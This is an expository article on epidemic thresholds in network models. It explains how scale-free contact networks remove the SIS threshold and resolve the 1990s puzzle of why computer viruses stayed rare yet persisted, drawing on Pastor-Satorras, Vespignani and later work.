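# Vanishing epidemic thresholds on scale-free networks and the persistence of computer viruses

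## What is an epidemic threshold, and why did computer viruses not fit it?

An epidemic threshold is the level of contagiousness that separates infections that die out quickly from those that can persist in a population. The idea is standard in mathematical models of human disease. In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM began to apply such models to computer viruses, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. By 1998, one of them had listed as an open research problem that viruses stayed very rare yet did not disappear, which did not fit the models. In 2001, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, traced the mismatch to the assumed pattern of contacts between machines. They argued that the threshold vanishes when a few machines have an enormous number of contacts.

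### Nodes, links and two kinds of epidemic

A network consists of nodes, here machines (or people), and links, the paths along which infection can pass, for instance between two people who swap floppy disks. A node's degree, k, is the number of links it has, and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree over the whole network. In a small office with a file server and three PCs, where each PC exchanges files only with the server, the server has degree 3, each PC has degree 1, and ⟨k⟩ is 6/4, or 1.5.

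In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, every node is either healthy or infected. An infected node transmits along each link to a healthy neighbour at rate ν and recovers at rate δ, after which it is as vulnerable as before. The ratio λ = ν/δ, called the spreading rate, determines the outcome. Suppose the office staff take an average of one week to clean an infected machine, and the virus takes an average of two weeks to cross any given link, so that λ is 0.5. If only the server has the virus, its three links together transmit at a rate of 1.5 per week against a cleaning rate of 1 per week, so the chance that it infects a PC before the staff clean it is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If only one PC has the virus, the chance that it infects the server before the staff clean the PC is 0.5/1.5, or one third. After the staff clean the server, a PC that it infected the week before can reinfect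 it.

The other common model, susceptible-infected-removed (SIR), rules out that last step, because a node that recovers is immune for good. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, gives influenza as the everyday example of SIS and mumps as that of SIR. For a computer, removal can mean that someone has patched the machine, as in the SIR model of Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié. An SIR outbreak in the four-machine office ends after at most four recoveries, because each machine can be infected only once, whereas an SIS outbreak can keep reinfecting machines until they all happen to be clean at once. Disinfecting a PC in the 1990s usually removed the virus but left open the route it had used to get in, so SIS was the natural model for the viruses of that time, and the puzzle arose in that model.

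### Where the threshold comes from

Now let the network be large, and let all its nodes have about the same degree ⟨k⟩. Write ρ for the prevalence, the fraction of nodes infected at a given time, and measure time in units of the average length of an infection, so that the recovery rate is 1. The prevalence then changes as

dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ).

The loss term, −ρ, is recovery. The gain term counts new infections. A fraction ρ of the nodes is infected, and each of them transmits at rate λ along ⟨k⟩ links. A transmission causes a new infection only if the node at the other end is healthy, which has probability 1 − ρ. This mean-field calculation replaces a node's actual neighbours with an average neighbour. That is not quite accurate, because a node that has just been infected has at least one neighbour that is more likely than average to be infected, the one that infected it.

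A steady level requires dρ/dt = 0. One solution is ρ = 0, no infection at all. The other is

ρ = 1 − 1/(λ⟨k⟩),

which is positive only if λ⟨k⟩ is greater than 1. So the epidemic threshold is

λc = 1/⟨k⟩.

When nearly all its neighbours are healthy, an infected node infects λ⟨k⟩ of them on average before it recovers. If λ⟨k⟩ is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the one before, and the prevalence decays exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(1 − λ⟨k⟩) units of time. If λ⟨k⟩ is above one, the prevalence grows exponentially at first. Growth then slows as more of the infected nodes' neighbours are already infected, and the prevalence levels off at the steady value.

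With ⟨k⟩ = 6 the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167. At λ = 0.15 an infected node infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks by a factor of e every ten recovery times. At λ = 0.20 it infects 1.2 others, and the prevalence settles at one sixth of all nodes. At λ = 0.25 the prevalence settles at one third, so it climbs steeply once λ passes the threshold.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked this calculation by simulation in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, a longer companion to their 2001 letter. They used Watts and Strogatz's small-world network, which is built by linking each node in a ring to its nearest neighbours (six here) and then moving some of the links to random destinations. On networks of between a thousand and three million nodes, they infected half the nodes, ran the SIS process until the prevalence was steady, and averaged over at least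 a hundred starting configurations. The prevalence fell to zero at λ = 0.1643 ± 0.01, compared with a predicted 0.1666. Above that threshold, it rose almost in proportion to the distance from the threshold, with a fitted exponent of 0.97 ± 0.04, compared with 1 in the equation. Below the threshold, the infection decayed exponentially, and the average lifetime of an outbreak did not depend on the size of the network.

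The simulation agrees well with the simple threshold, though the test was fairly easy. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani rewired every link that the recipe allows, which leaves little of the ring's local structure and makes the network close to random. In a random network, an average neighbour is a reasonable approximation of a real one. The simulation shows that the simple threshold is accurate when degrees vary little and contacts are well mixed.

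### What it means for an infection to persist

On a finite network, every SIS outbreak eventually ends, even above the threshold, where the equation gives a steady level of infection that lasts forever. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain why using a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between a fixed set of states. A network of N nodes, each healthy or infected, has 2^N possible states (16 for the small office). Once every node is healthy, the process stays in that state, because the infection can only come from an infected node. From every other state, there is some chance of a run of recoveries that leads there. The outbreak may end in a few days, or it may last for something like the age of the universe, which for practical purposes is forever.

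A rough calculation shows why an outbreak above the threshold can survive so long. A node recovers within one average infection length with probability 0.63. The probability that a hundred infected nodes all recover in that span, even if none is reinfected, is about 10^−20, and each further infected node multiplies this by 0.63. Outbreaks usually end over a longer period in which recoveries happen to outnumber new infections, but well above the threshold the chance of such a period also shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Below the threshold, the infection has no steady level and soon dies out whatever the size of the network. In this literature, an infection "persists" when its survival time grows very fast with the number of nodes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concede in an endnote to their letter that an infection has a chance of surviving forever only on an infinite network.

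### Epidemic models for computer viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, were among the first to model computer viruses this way, in papers published in 1991 and 1993. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the Kephart–White model as a network of machines joined by directed links, where each machine can infect those it links to. It has a "birth rate" for infection along each link and a "death rate" at which infected machines are cured. The equation for the number of infected machines is the one above with different symbols, and the threshold is the same 1/⟨k⟩.

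IBM also had six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies and more of them in the United States than elsewhere, which White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe in *Computer Viruses*. For every incident, the companies logged the date, the place, the virus and the number of infected PCs and diskettes. An incident began when a virus got into an organisation from outside, so the number of incidents per machine should rise and fall with the number of infected machines in the world. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, by Kephart and White, presents this method as an alternative to surveys that asked security managers about their own organisations. This indirect measure shows trends in the world's infections and which viruses are common, but not how many machines are infected worldwide.

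Records showed that viruses were less common and spread more slowly than many people feared at the time. Thousands of viruses for the DOS operating system existed by 1995, but fewer than a tenth had appeared in a real incident. Ten viruses accounted for over two thirds of the incidents in the latest year. A successful virus took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common affected only a small percentage of computers. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) had already reported that successful viruses spread far more slowly than the exponential growth some people claimed.

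For a while the models seemed able to explain this. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the failure of most viruses partly to their being below the threshold, and the slow growth of the rest to localised software exchange. People mostly swap disks with the same few colleagues, so a virus soon runs out of uninfected machines nearby and spreads outwards slowly. White and colleagues found that growth can be roughly linear with this kind of sharing. The 1993 paper separately attributes the surprisingly low level of infection inside well-run companies to a "kill signal", in which staff who find one infected machine also check the machines around it.

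None of this explains why viruses were rare among the world's computers. White and colleagues published a simulation of 100 machines in which the birth rate was five times the death rate. At those rates, the steady-state formula predicts a plateau of 80 infected machines. Real viruses that had passed the threshold infected a far smaller share of machines.

### White's open problem

The 1995 paper still held that epidemic models could explain the major features of virus spread. Three years later White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, a talk to the Virus Bulletin conference in Munich, told an audience of anti-virus specialists that something was wrong with them. He took the simplest case, in which any machine can infect any other, and in which the birth rate is the total rate at which one infected machine infects others. The steady prevalence is then

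1 − (death rate)/(birth rate),

and the same expression gives the probability that a virus released on a single machine establishes itself at all, instead of dying out by bad luck among the first few. A virus whose birth rate is twice its death rate should succeed in half of all attempts, and should then occupy half of all machines. White's evidence was that few of the world's machines had a virus at any given time, and that of some twenty thousand known viruses only a few hundred had appeared in customers' incidents. Both facts fit the formula only if the birth rate of virtually every virus is larger than its death rate by a hair. White called this "a coincidence too remarkable to believe".

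For a virus to persist at a prevalence of one machine in a thousand, its birth rate has to exceed its death rate by 0.1%. On the network with ⟨k⟩ = 6, any virus that persists at or below that prevalence must have a spreading rate between 0.16667 and 0.16683. Viruses differed in how they infected a machine and how visible they were, and users differed in how often they ran a scanner. None of these differences would push the ratio of the two rates towards one particular number. Such tuning also wouldn't fit the record very well, because a virus only 0.1% above the threshold takes a thousand times the length of an infection to grow by a factor of e. If an infection lasts a week, that is nineteen years, but the successful viruses had become widespread in months or a few years.

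Among the explanations White considered was that viruses may never reach their steady level because the computing environment changes first. Users move from DOS to Windows, or update their anti-virus software, and a virus that was still spreading stops growing. There was good evidence for such changes. The Brain virus, one of the earliest, spread on the diskettes from which PCs used to start, and White and colleagues had linked its decline to the arrival of hard disks. White objected that interrupted growth does not explain why so few viruses ever began to spread. That objection seems weaker than he made it, since the 1993 paper had already explained that many viruses fall below the threshold. It is harder for any explanation of this sort to account for why so many viruses, written at different times for different routes of infection, all stopped at a low level.

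White also asked whether some groups of machines, such as those on college campuses, where people shared a lot of software, might be permanently infected and keep reinfecting the rest. But if contacts are local, a campus infects only its surroundings. The virus can travel further only if the wider population is itself above the threshold, which leaves the original puzzle unsolved. Similarly, networks made of clusters within clusters could keep one cluster infected but did not explain the low level of infection elsewhere. White guessed that a successful model would need both clusters and a minority of unusually infectious machines within each. He hoped such a model would produce a prevalence that changes only a little when the infectiousness of a virus changes a lot.

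The models White criticised let some users have more contacts than others, but he objected that they scattered these users at random through the population. He wanted to change the position of well-connected users in the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani kept the random scattering and the SIS model, and changed how many contacts the best-connected users have.

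## How does a scale-free network remove the threshold?

The threshold 1/⟨k⟩ rests on the assumption that every node has the average degree, which is a reasonable approximation when degrees vary little. In a scale-free network, however, the share of nodes with degree k, P(k), falls only as fast as k^−γ, and a few hubs have hundreds or thousands of times the average number of links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani repeated the mean-field calculation for such a network, letting a node's chance of infection depend on its degree, and found a threshold of zero.

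### How a network grows hubs

They built their test network with a method that the physicists Barabási and Albert had published in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). The network starts with a few unconnected nodes. At each step a new node arrives and forms m links to existing nodes, choosing each with probability proportional to its current degree. A node with twenty links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with two. Barabási and Albert had in mind web pages, whose creators tend to link to pages that are already well known, and scientific papers, whose authors tend to cite what others cite. *The shortest path to complex networks* traces the idea back to Yule in 1925 and Simon in 1955, and its use for growing networks to Price in 1976.

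A short calculation, which Barabási, Albert and Jeong set out in *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, gives the degrees that result. After t steps the network has about t nodes and mt links. Every link has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2mt. Each step brings m new links, and node i receives on average a share k_i/2mt of them, where k_i is its current degree. Its degree therefore grows at the rate

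dk_i/dt = m × k_i/(2mt) = k_i/(2t).

If the node arrived at time t_i with m links, the solution is

k_i = m√(t/t_i).

The oldest nodes have the most links. A node has more than k links only if it arrived before time m²t/k², and since nodes arrive at a steady pace, the fraction that did so is m²/k². The rate at which this fraction falls as k increases is the share of nodes with degree k:

P(k) = 2m²/k³.

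So γ is 3 whatever the value of m, and the average degree is 2m.

With m = 3 the average degree is 6, as in the earlier small-world simulation. One node in a hundred has at least 30 links, and one in ten thousand has at least 300. In a random network with the same average, where any two nodes are equally likely to share a link, fewer than three nodes in a trillion would have at least 30.

Barabási and Albert simulated their model and measured an exponent of 2.9 ± 0.1. They also tested it without preferential attachment and then without growth. If new nodes attach to old ones without preference, large degrees become exponentially rare. If preference remains but no new nodes arrive, a power law appears at first but disappears as the network fills with links. Their exponents for real networks ranged from 2.1 for links to web pages to about 4 for the power grid of the western United States, so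 a model that always gives 3 cannot describe them all accurately. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used it as a toy model because it is easy to generate and keeps the algebra short.

### An equation for each degree

The homogeneous equation followed a single number, the prevalence ρ. Its replacement follows ρ_k, the probability that a node with k links is infected:

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ.

The loss term is recovery, as before. In the gain term, the node is healthy with probability 1 − ρ_k. It has k links, and at the far end of each there is an infected node with probability Θ, which transmits at rate λ. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the steady state

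ρ_k = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ).

For a node with few links, the probability of infection is nearly proportional to its degree. For a large enough hub it approaches one.

It would be tempting to put Θ equal to ρ, on the grounds that a neighbour is just another node. But links lead to hubs more often than random choice does. In the four-machine office, where a server has a link to each of three PCs, a person who picks a machine at random picks the server one time in four. A person who picks one end of a cable at random arrives at the server half the time, because three of the six cable ends are there. In general, a random link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. In the Barabási–Albert network with m = 3, the 1% of nodes that have 30 links or more hold 10% of all link ends. The hubs are also the nodes most likely to be infected, so both effects push Θ above ρ. Adding up over all degrees,

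Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k)ρ_k.

This step assumes that the degree at one end of a link is unrelated to the degree at the other.

### Where the threshold goes

Each of the two unknowns now depends on the other. Putting the steady-state expression for ρ_k into the formula for Θ leaves one equation in one unknown:

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) × λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ).

Θ = 0, no infection, always solves it. To see when there is a second solution, plot the right-hand side as a curve against Θ and the left-hand side as a straight line of slope 1. The curve starts at zero, bends downwards as Θ grows, and is still below 1 when Θ reaches 1. It can therefore cross the line again only if it starts out steeper than the line. When Θ is tiny the denominator is practically 1, and the right-hand side becomes λΘ Σk²P(k)/⟨k⟩. The sum is ⟨k²⟩, the average of the squared degree, so the initial slope is λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. An infection can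 persist if this is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

The 2001 letter solves the equation directly for the Barabási–Albert network. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* (2002), a review chapter by the same two physicists, derives the general condition.

Degree enters squared because a node with ten times as many links is ten times as likely to catch the infection and, once infected, transmits it to ten times as many others. A node at the end of a random link has on average ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links, so λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ replaces λ⟨k⟩ as the number of infections that each early case causes. If every node has the same degree, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² and the threshold is the same as before. Moderate variation in degree lowers it only slightly. In a random network with an average degree of 6, ⟨k²⟩ is 42 and the threshold is 0.143 instead of 0.167.

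In the Barabási–Albert network, the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows. There are a hundred times fewer nodes with between 30 and 300 links than with between 3 and 30, but their squared degrees are a hundred times larger, so the two groups contribute equally to ⟨k²⟩. For m = 3, each tenfold range of degree adds about 41, and an infinite network has infinitely many such ranges. Its ⟨k²⟩ is therefore infinite, while its average degree is still 6, so λc is zero.

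### The prevalence of a weak infection

Without a threshold, what matters is how many nodes a weak infection reaches. For the Barabási–Albert network Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani treat the degree as a continuous quantity and turn the sums into integrals. If Θ is not zero, the equation for it becomes

1/(mλ) = ln(1 + 1/(mλΘ)),

which has a solution for every positive λ, however small. Averaging ρ_k over all nodes then gives, for small λ,

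ρ ≈ 2exp(−1/mλ).

With m = 3 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is −3.33 and the formula gives a prevalence of about 7%, slightly above the 6.5% from the full solution of the equations. The prevalence falls to about 0.25% at λ = 0.05 and to about three nodes in a million at λ = 0.025. All three infections would die out on a homogeneous network of the same average degree, where the threshold is 0.167. The few infections are spread very unevenly. At λ = 0.05, a node with three links is infected about 0.13% of the time and a node with a thousand links about 30% of the time.

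Hubs help only weak infections in this way. When λ is about 0.3, the equations for the two kinds of network give the same prevalence, roughly 45%. At higher λ, prevalence is lower in the scale-free network. Half of its nodes have about four links or fewer, and these nodes are harder to keep infected.

Infections stay rare over a much wider range of λ on a scale-free network than on a homogeneous one, which matters for White's puzzle. With m = 3, the formula gives a prevalence between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred when λ is between about 0.034 and 0.063. On the homogeneous network, the same range of prevalence requires λ to lie within about 1% above the threshold. Viruses on the scale-free network would therefore all have to be weak, but not equally weak, so the coincidence that White could not believe in is no longer needed. White also wanted a prevalence that barely responds to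 large changes in infectiousness. The scale-free network provides this only in part, since halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 still cuts the prevalence almost thirtyfold.

### The simulations

Mean-field calculations can mislead, so Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also simulated the SIS model on Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million nodes, with m = 3, using the same procedure as on the small-world network. The prevalence fell smoothly as λ fell, with no transition at 0.167. The logarithm of the prevalence plotted against 1/λ gave a straight line, as the formula predicts, and the line was the same for networks of 100,000 to 8.5 million nodes. This is good evidence that there was no ordinary threshold within the range they simulated, because near such a threshold the prevalence would have depended on the size of the network.

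The slope of the line agrees less well. The theoretical expression is exp(−1/mλ) with m = 3, whereas Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani fitted 2.5 in place of the 3. They describe the agreement as good, but because the value is in an exponent, the difference alone lowers the prevalence by a factor of almost four at λ = 0.05. The worked percentages above are therefore better read as orders of magnitude.

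Some runs began with a single infected node. On networks of a million nodes, with λ between 0.05 and 0.065, the outbreaks grew as a power of time, which is slower than the exponential growth on the small-world network. At λ = 0.065, outbreaks lasted longer on larger networks, over sizes from 6,250 to 500,000 nodes. On the small-world network, size did not affect how long outbreaks lasted below the threshold.

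### Other exponents

The Barabási–Albert network has γ = 3, which turns out to be the borderline case. The longer of the two 2001 papers works through the other exponents, for infinite networks whose smallest degree is m:

| Exponent | Threshold λc | Prevalence for λ just above λc |
|---|---|---|
| γ between 2 and 3 | 0 | proportional to λ^(1/(3−γ)) |
| γ = 3 | 0 | about 2exp(−1/mλ) |
| γ between 3 and 4 | (γ−3)/[m(γ−2)] | proportional to (λ−λc)^(1/(γ−3)) |
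| γ above 4 | (γ−3)/[m(γ−2)] | proportional to λ−λc |

When γ is above 3, ⟨k²⟩ is finite and a threshold exists, though hubs still lower it. With γ = 3.5 and m = 3, the average degree is 5 and the threshold is 0.11, compared with 0.2 for a homogeneous network. When γ is between 3 and 4, prevalence rises very slowly as λ passes the threshold, so an infection just above the threshold remains rare. The network behaves like a homogeneous one only when γ is above 4, where prevalence rises linearly from the threshold.

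The formula that gives an exponentially small prevalence applies at γ = 3, but at γ = 2.5 the prevalence falls only as the square of λ. This weakens Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's argument that an exponentially small prevalence compensates for the missing threshold. They considered the argument particularly relevant to the internet, for which they quote an exponent of about 2.5. Solving their equations for γ = 2.5 and an average degree of 6 gives a prevalence of about 5% at λ = 0.05, twenty times the figure for γ = 3. To keep an infection down to one node in a thousand, λ would have to be about 0.006. So the networks with the largest hubs, which most clearly lack a threshold, are also the ones where weak infections are most common.

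### Networks of finite size

No real network is infinite, and in a finite one ⟨k²⟩ is finite too. The threshold is then above zero, and its value depends on the largest hub. By the growth formula, the first nodes of a Barabási–Albert network have about m√N links by the time it has N nodes, or about 3,000 in a network of a million with m = 3. If the degrees stop there, ⟨k²⟩ is about m² ln N. Dividing the average degree, 2m, by this gives the result that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002):

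λc ≈ 2/(m ln N).

For γ between 2 and 3, the largest degree grows faster, as mN^(1/(γ−1)), and the threshold falls as a power of the network's size, N^(−(3−γ)/(γ−1)). At γ = 2.5 the threshold is N^(−1/3)/m. All entries in the table are calculated from the two formulas for networks with an average degree of about 6, which means m = 3 at γ = 3 and m = 2 at γ = 2.5.

| Nodes | Largest degree, γ = 3 | λc, γ = 3 | Largest degree, γ = 2.5 | λc, γ = 2.5 | λc, homogeneous |
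|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 300 | 0.072 | 930 | 0.023 | 0.167 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 0.048 | 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.167 |
| 1 billion | 95,000 | 0.032 | 2 million | 0.0005 | 0.167 |

At γ = 3 the threshold falls very slowly as the network grows, and halving it requires squaring the number of nodes. With a billion nodes it is still 0.032, a fifth of the homogeneous value, and an infection with λ = 0.025 would die out on every network in that column. At γ = 2.5 the threshold falls by a factor of ten each time the network grows a thousandfold, and for a billion nodes it is so low that hardly any infection would fall below it. The threshold of a large network therefore depends heavily on whether its exponent is nearer to 3 or to 2.5.

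The logarithm also explains why outbreaks lasted longer on larger networks in the 2001 simulations. At m = 3, the threshold falls to 0.065 when the network has roughly 28,000 nodes. A spreading rate of λ = 0.065 was therefore below the threshold for the smallest networks in that series and above it for the largest.

Network size affects the threshold only because larger networks have larger hubs. If something else limits the degree, such as how many contacts one machine can handle, the threshold stays above zero even on an infinite network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the threshold for this case, using a P(k) that follows the power law up to a characteristic degree and drops off exponentially beyond it. For γ = 2.5 and a limit of 100 to 1,000 links, the threshold is about a tenth of the homogeneous value, 1/⟨k⟩, which is therefore a serious overestimate even when the hubs are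 of quite ordinary size. The same threshold formulas hold for the SIR model, in which each node can be infected only once.

A finite network just above its threshold has very little infection. For γ below 3, the prevalence in this range is proportional to λ − λc, as on a homogeneous network, but is also multiplied by N^(−1/(γ−1)). For a million nodes at γ = 2.5, that factor is one in ten thousand.

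### What a hub has to do

The squared degree in ⟨k²⟩ assumes that a node's transmission and exposure both rise in proportion to its number of links, so a hub with 3,000 links transmits at 3,000 times the rate of a node with one link and is 3,000 times as exposed. But a person with 3,000 names in an address book may exchange files with only twenty of them in a week. *Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model with Mitigation on Scale-Free Networks* (2026) notes that a finite threshold can return, even on a scale-free network, if transmission saturates at highly connected nodes. In the calculation, such a hub counts as a node with far fewer links, and if this happens to all the large hubs, ⟨k²⟩ stops growing.

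The direction of the links also matters. So far every link has carried infection both ways, as when two people swap disks. But a worm that mails itself to every name in an address book travels from the owner to the contacts, who may not have the owner's address. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (Müller and Metz, 2025) calculated the threshold for one-way links, using an approximation that keeps the actual links and ignores correlations between the states of neighbours. The threshold depended on the average degree and not on the degree distribution. The derivation above suggests why. If the number of links into a node is unrelated to the number out of it, the nodes most likely to catch an infection are no better than average at transmitting it, and the derivation loses one of its two factors of k. A scale-free network of one-way links can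 therefore have an ordinary threshold, unless the machines that receive from many others also send to many others.

### When the degrees of neighbours are related

The derivation also assumed that a link from a hub is as likely as any other link to lead to a second hub, which is not true of many real networks. In social networks, people with many contacts tend to know one another, while in technological networks hubs tend to link to nodes with few links, which is called disassortative mixing. It seems plausible that an infection would spread less easily from hub to hub if nodes with few links always lie in between, and in 2002 several groups argued that strong correlations of this sort could restore the threshold.

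Boguñá and Pastor-Satorras, in *Epidemic spreading in correlated complex networks* (2002), worked out the general condition. They replaced the single Θ with a separate value for each degree, using P(k′|k), the probability that a link from a node of degree k leads to a node of degree k′. The quantity kP(k′|k) is then the average number of neighbours of degree k′ that a node of degree k has. Arranged in a table with a row and a column for every degree, these numbers form a matrix, and the threshold is

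λc = 1/Λ,

where Λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Roughly, Λ is the number of neighbours a typical early case has, once the infection has settled into the mix of degrees in which it grows fastest. Without correlations Λ equals ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ and the earlier formula returns. That formula had worked for the Barabási–Albert network, which they took as a sign that the degrees of neighbours there are practically unrelated.

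Boguñá and Pastor-Satorras tested the condition on a growing network with correlated degrees but no very large hubs. The eigenvalue gave a threshold of 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the same degrees without correlations. In simulations on up to ten million nodes, the estimates were 0.11 ± 0.02 with correlations and 0.21 ± 0.01 without, so correlations lowered the threshold by more than the calculation predicted. They thought correlations might also turn a zero threshold into a positive one on a scale-free network.

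The next paper excluded that possibility for correlations between pairs of neighbours. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* (2003), start from a simple matter of counting: there are as many links from nodes of degree k to nodes of degree k′ as there are in the other direction. It follows that

⟨k²⟩ = Σ k′P(k′) × (average degree of the neighbours of nodes with degree k′).

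The office, which is as disassortative as a network can be, is easy to check. Its squared degrees are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3. The PCs are three quarters of the machines, and each has degree 1 and a neighbour of degree 3, so they contribute 3/4 × 1 × 3 = 2.25. The server is one quarter of the machines and has degree 3 and neighbours of degree 1, so it contributes 1/4 × 3 × 1 = 0.75. The total is again 3.

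For γ up to 3, the left-hand side grows without limit, so the right-hand side must too. Since the average degree is finite, the neighbours of at least some nodes must have an average degree that grows without limit. If hubs link to small nodes instead of to one another, those small nodes have hubs for neighbours, and the infection goes from hub to hub in two steps instead of one. Boguñá and colleagues use this unbounded growth to show that Λ also grows without limit, so λc goes to zero whatever the correlations between neighbours.

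Correlations can still change how quickly the threshold falls as finite networks grow. In *Epidemic spreading on multigraphs*, Lorenzoni, Cota and colleagues (2026) ran the SIS model on two versions of a network with γ = 2.4. Both versions had the same list of degrees and were built by joining link ends at random. With hubs this large, random joining often links the same two hubs several times. One version kept these repeated links, while the other rejected them, which diverted the hubs' surplus links to small nodes and made the network disassortative. The threshold, taken as the value of λ at which the prevalence fluctuated most, fell as N^−0.42 (± 0.03) with the repeated links and as N^−0.34 (± 0.01) without them. Growing the network a hundredfold therefore cuts the threshold about sevenfold with repeated links and about fivefold without them.

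This is also a good test of the 2002 finite-size formula, which predicts an exponent of −0.43 at γ = 2.4. Simulations of the uncorrelated version gave almost exactly that value. For values of γ this low, the mean-field threshold seems to fall at the correct rate as the network grows.

Boguñá and colleagues' argument covers only correlations between direct neighbours. They exclude networks with correlations over longer chains of nodes, and networks in which nodes have a position and link mainly to others nearby. The localised disk-swapping that the IBM researchers described forms a network of the second kind, where the degrees alone do not imply a zero threshold.

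All the formulas here also rely on the simplifying assumption that the chance of a node's neighbour being infected depends at most on the node's degree, not on whether the node itself was infected a moment ago. In effect, each node gets new neighbours at every instant. On a fixed network, however, a hub that recovers still has the neighbours it just infected, and any of them can reinfect it.

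## How can a weak infection survive, and for how long?

Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013) point out in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* that the 2001 calculation is exact for a network that reshuffles its links much faster than nodes recover. Most real links last longer than that. An address book changes little in the week or two that an infection may last, so a hub's neighbours have time to reinfect it. This reinfection sustains some outbreaks that would die out in the equations of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. It also removes the threshold on random networks with γ above 3, where those equations predict a nonzero one.

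### A threshold for fixed links

To keep track of the actual links, give every node i its own probability of infection, ρ_i, and let A_ij be 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 if they do not. Then

dρ_i/dt = −ρ_i + λ(1 − ρ_i) Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

The sum adds up the infection probabilities of node i's own neighbours. While infection is rare, 1 − ρ_i is practically 1. In a connected network there is then one pattern of probabilities in which the sum over neighbours is the same multiple, Λ, of each node's own probability. This pattern grows at the rate λΛ − 1, faster than any other, so the infection can spread if λ is above

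λc = 1/Λ.

Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links A, which has a row and a column for every node. The Λ in the previous section came from a different table, which had a row for every degree. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) credits this formula to Wang and colleagues, who argued for it in 2003.

In the four-machine office, the pattern is √3 for the server and 1 for each PC. The values of the server's neighbours add up to 3, which is √3 times the server's own value. Each PC's only neighbour is the server, whose value is √3 times the PC's. So Λ is √3, or about 1.73, and the threshold is about 0.58. By the same reasoning, a hub whose k neighbours have no other links has Λ = √k. Adding links to a network never lowers Λ, so on any network whose largest hub has kmax links, Λ is at least √kmax and the estimated threshold is at most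 1/√kmax. If the largest degree grows without limit as the network grows, the estimate goes to zero. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras stressed that this does not depend on ⟨k²⟩ becoming infinite.

For large random scale-free networks, Λ is roughly the larger of √kmax and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. When γ is below 2.5, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is larger and the 2001 threshold still applies. Above 2.5, √kmax is larger, so the threshold depends on the largest hub. A Barabási–Albert network of a million nodes with m = 3 has a hub with about 3,000 links, which puts the threshold at 0.018 instead of the 0.048 given by the 2001 formula. With γ = 3.5 and a smallest degree of 3, the 2001 formula gives about 0.11 however large the network is, while the estimate from the largest hub falls from 0.09 for ten thousand nodes to 0.036 for a million and 0.009 for a billion.

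Real networks can have a larger Λ than either quantity suggests. In *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks* (2012), Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues calculated Λ for a map of 192,244 internet routers. It was 109.5, although ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ was 38 and the square root of the largest number of links, 1,071, was about 33. The fastest-growing pattern of infection is spread over roughly a hundred routers, so a densely linked group probably explains the difference.

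The eigenvalue formula is an estimate. It treats the states of neighbours as independent, and it follows average probabilities, which can stay above zero forever, whereas a real outbreak ends when the last infected node recovers. The formula wrongly predicts that the threshold tends to zero on an ordinary random network, because the largest degree there grows, though very slowly, with the number of nodes. *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees* (Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues, 2019) proved that the true threshold is positive whenever large degrees are exponentially rare, as they are on such a network.

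### One hub and its neighbours

Consider a hub with k neighbours that have no other links. If λ is small, an infected hub infects about λk of them before it recovers. Each of those neighbours transmits the infection back with a probability of about λ before recovering, so the hub receives about λ²k transmissions on average. The infection therefore tends to persist if k is greater than 1/λ², which is 100 neighbours at λ = 0.1 and 10,000 at λ = 0.01. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found the same condition by solving the mean-field equations for this star-shaped network. In their solution for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 neighbours, the hub is infected 89% of the time and about 82 neighbours are infected at any moment.

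The infection around a single hub always ends eventually, when the hub recovers and then all its infected neighbours recover before any of them reinfects it. Suppose m neighbours are infected when the hub recovers. Each infected neighbour recovers at rate 1 and reinfects the hub at rate λ, so the chance that all m recover first is 1/(1 + λ)^m. For m = 82 and λ = 0.1, this is about one in 2,500. Since m is nearly proportional to k, the hub's number of neighbours, each additional neighbour reduces the chance by a roughly constant factor, and the lifetime of the infection grows exponentially with k.

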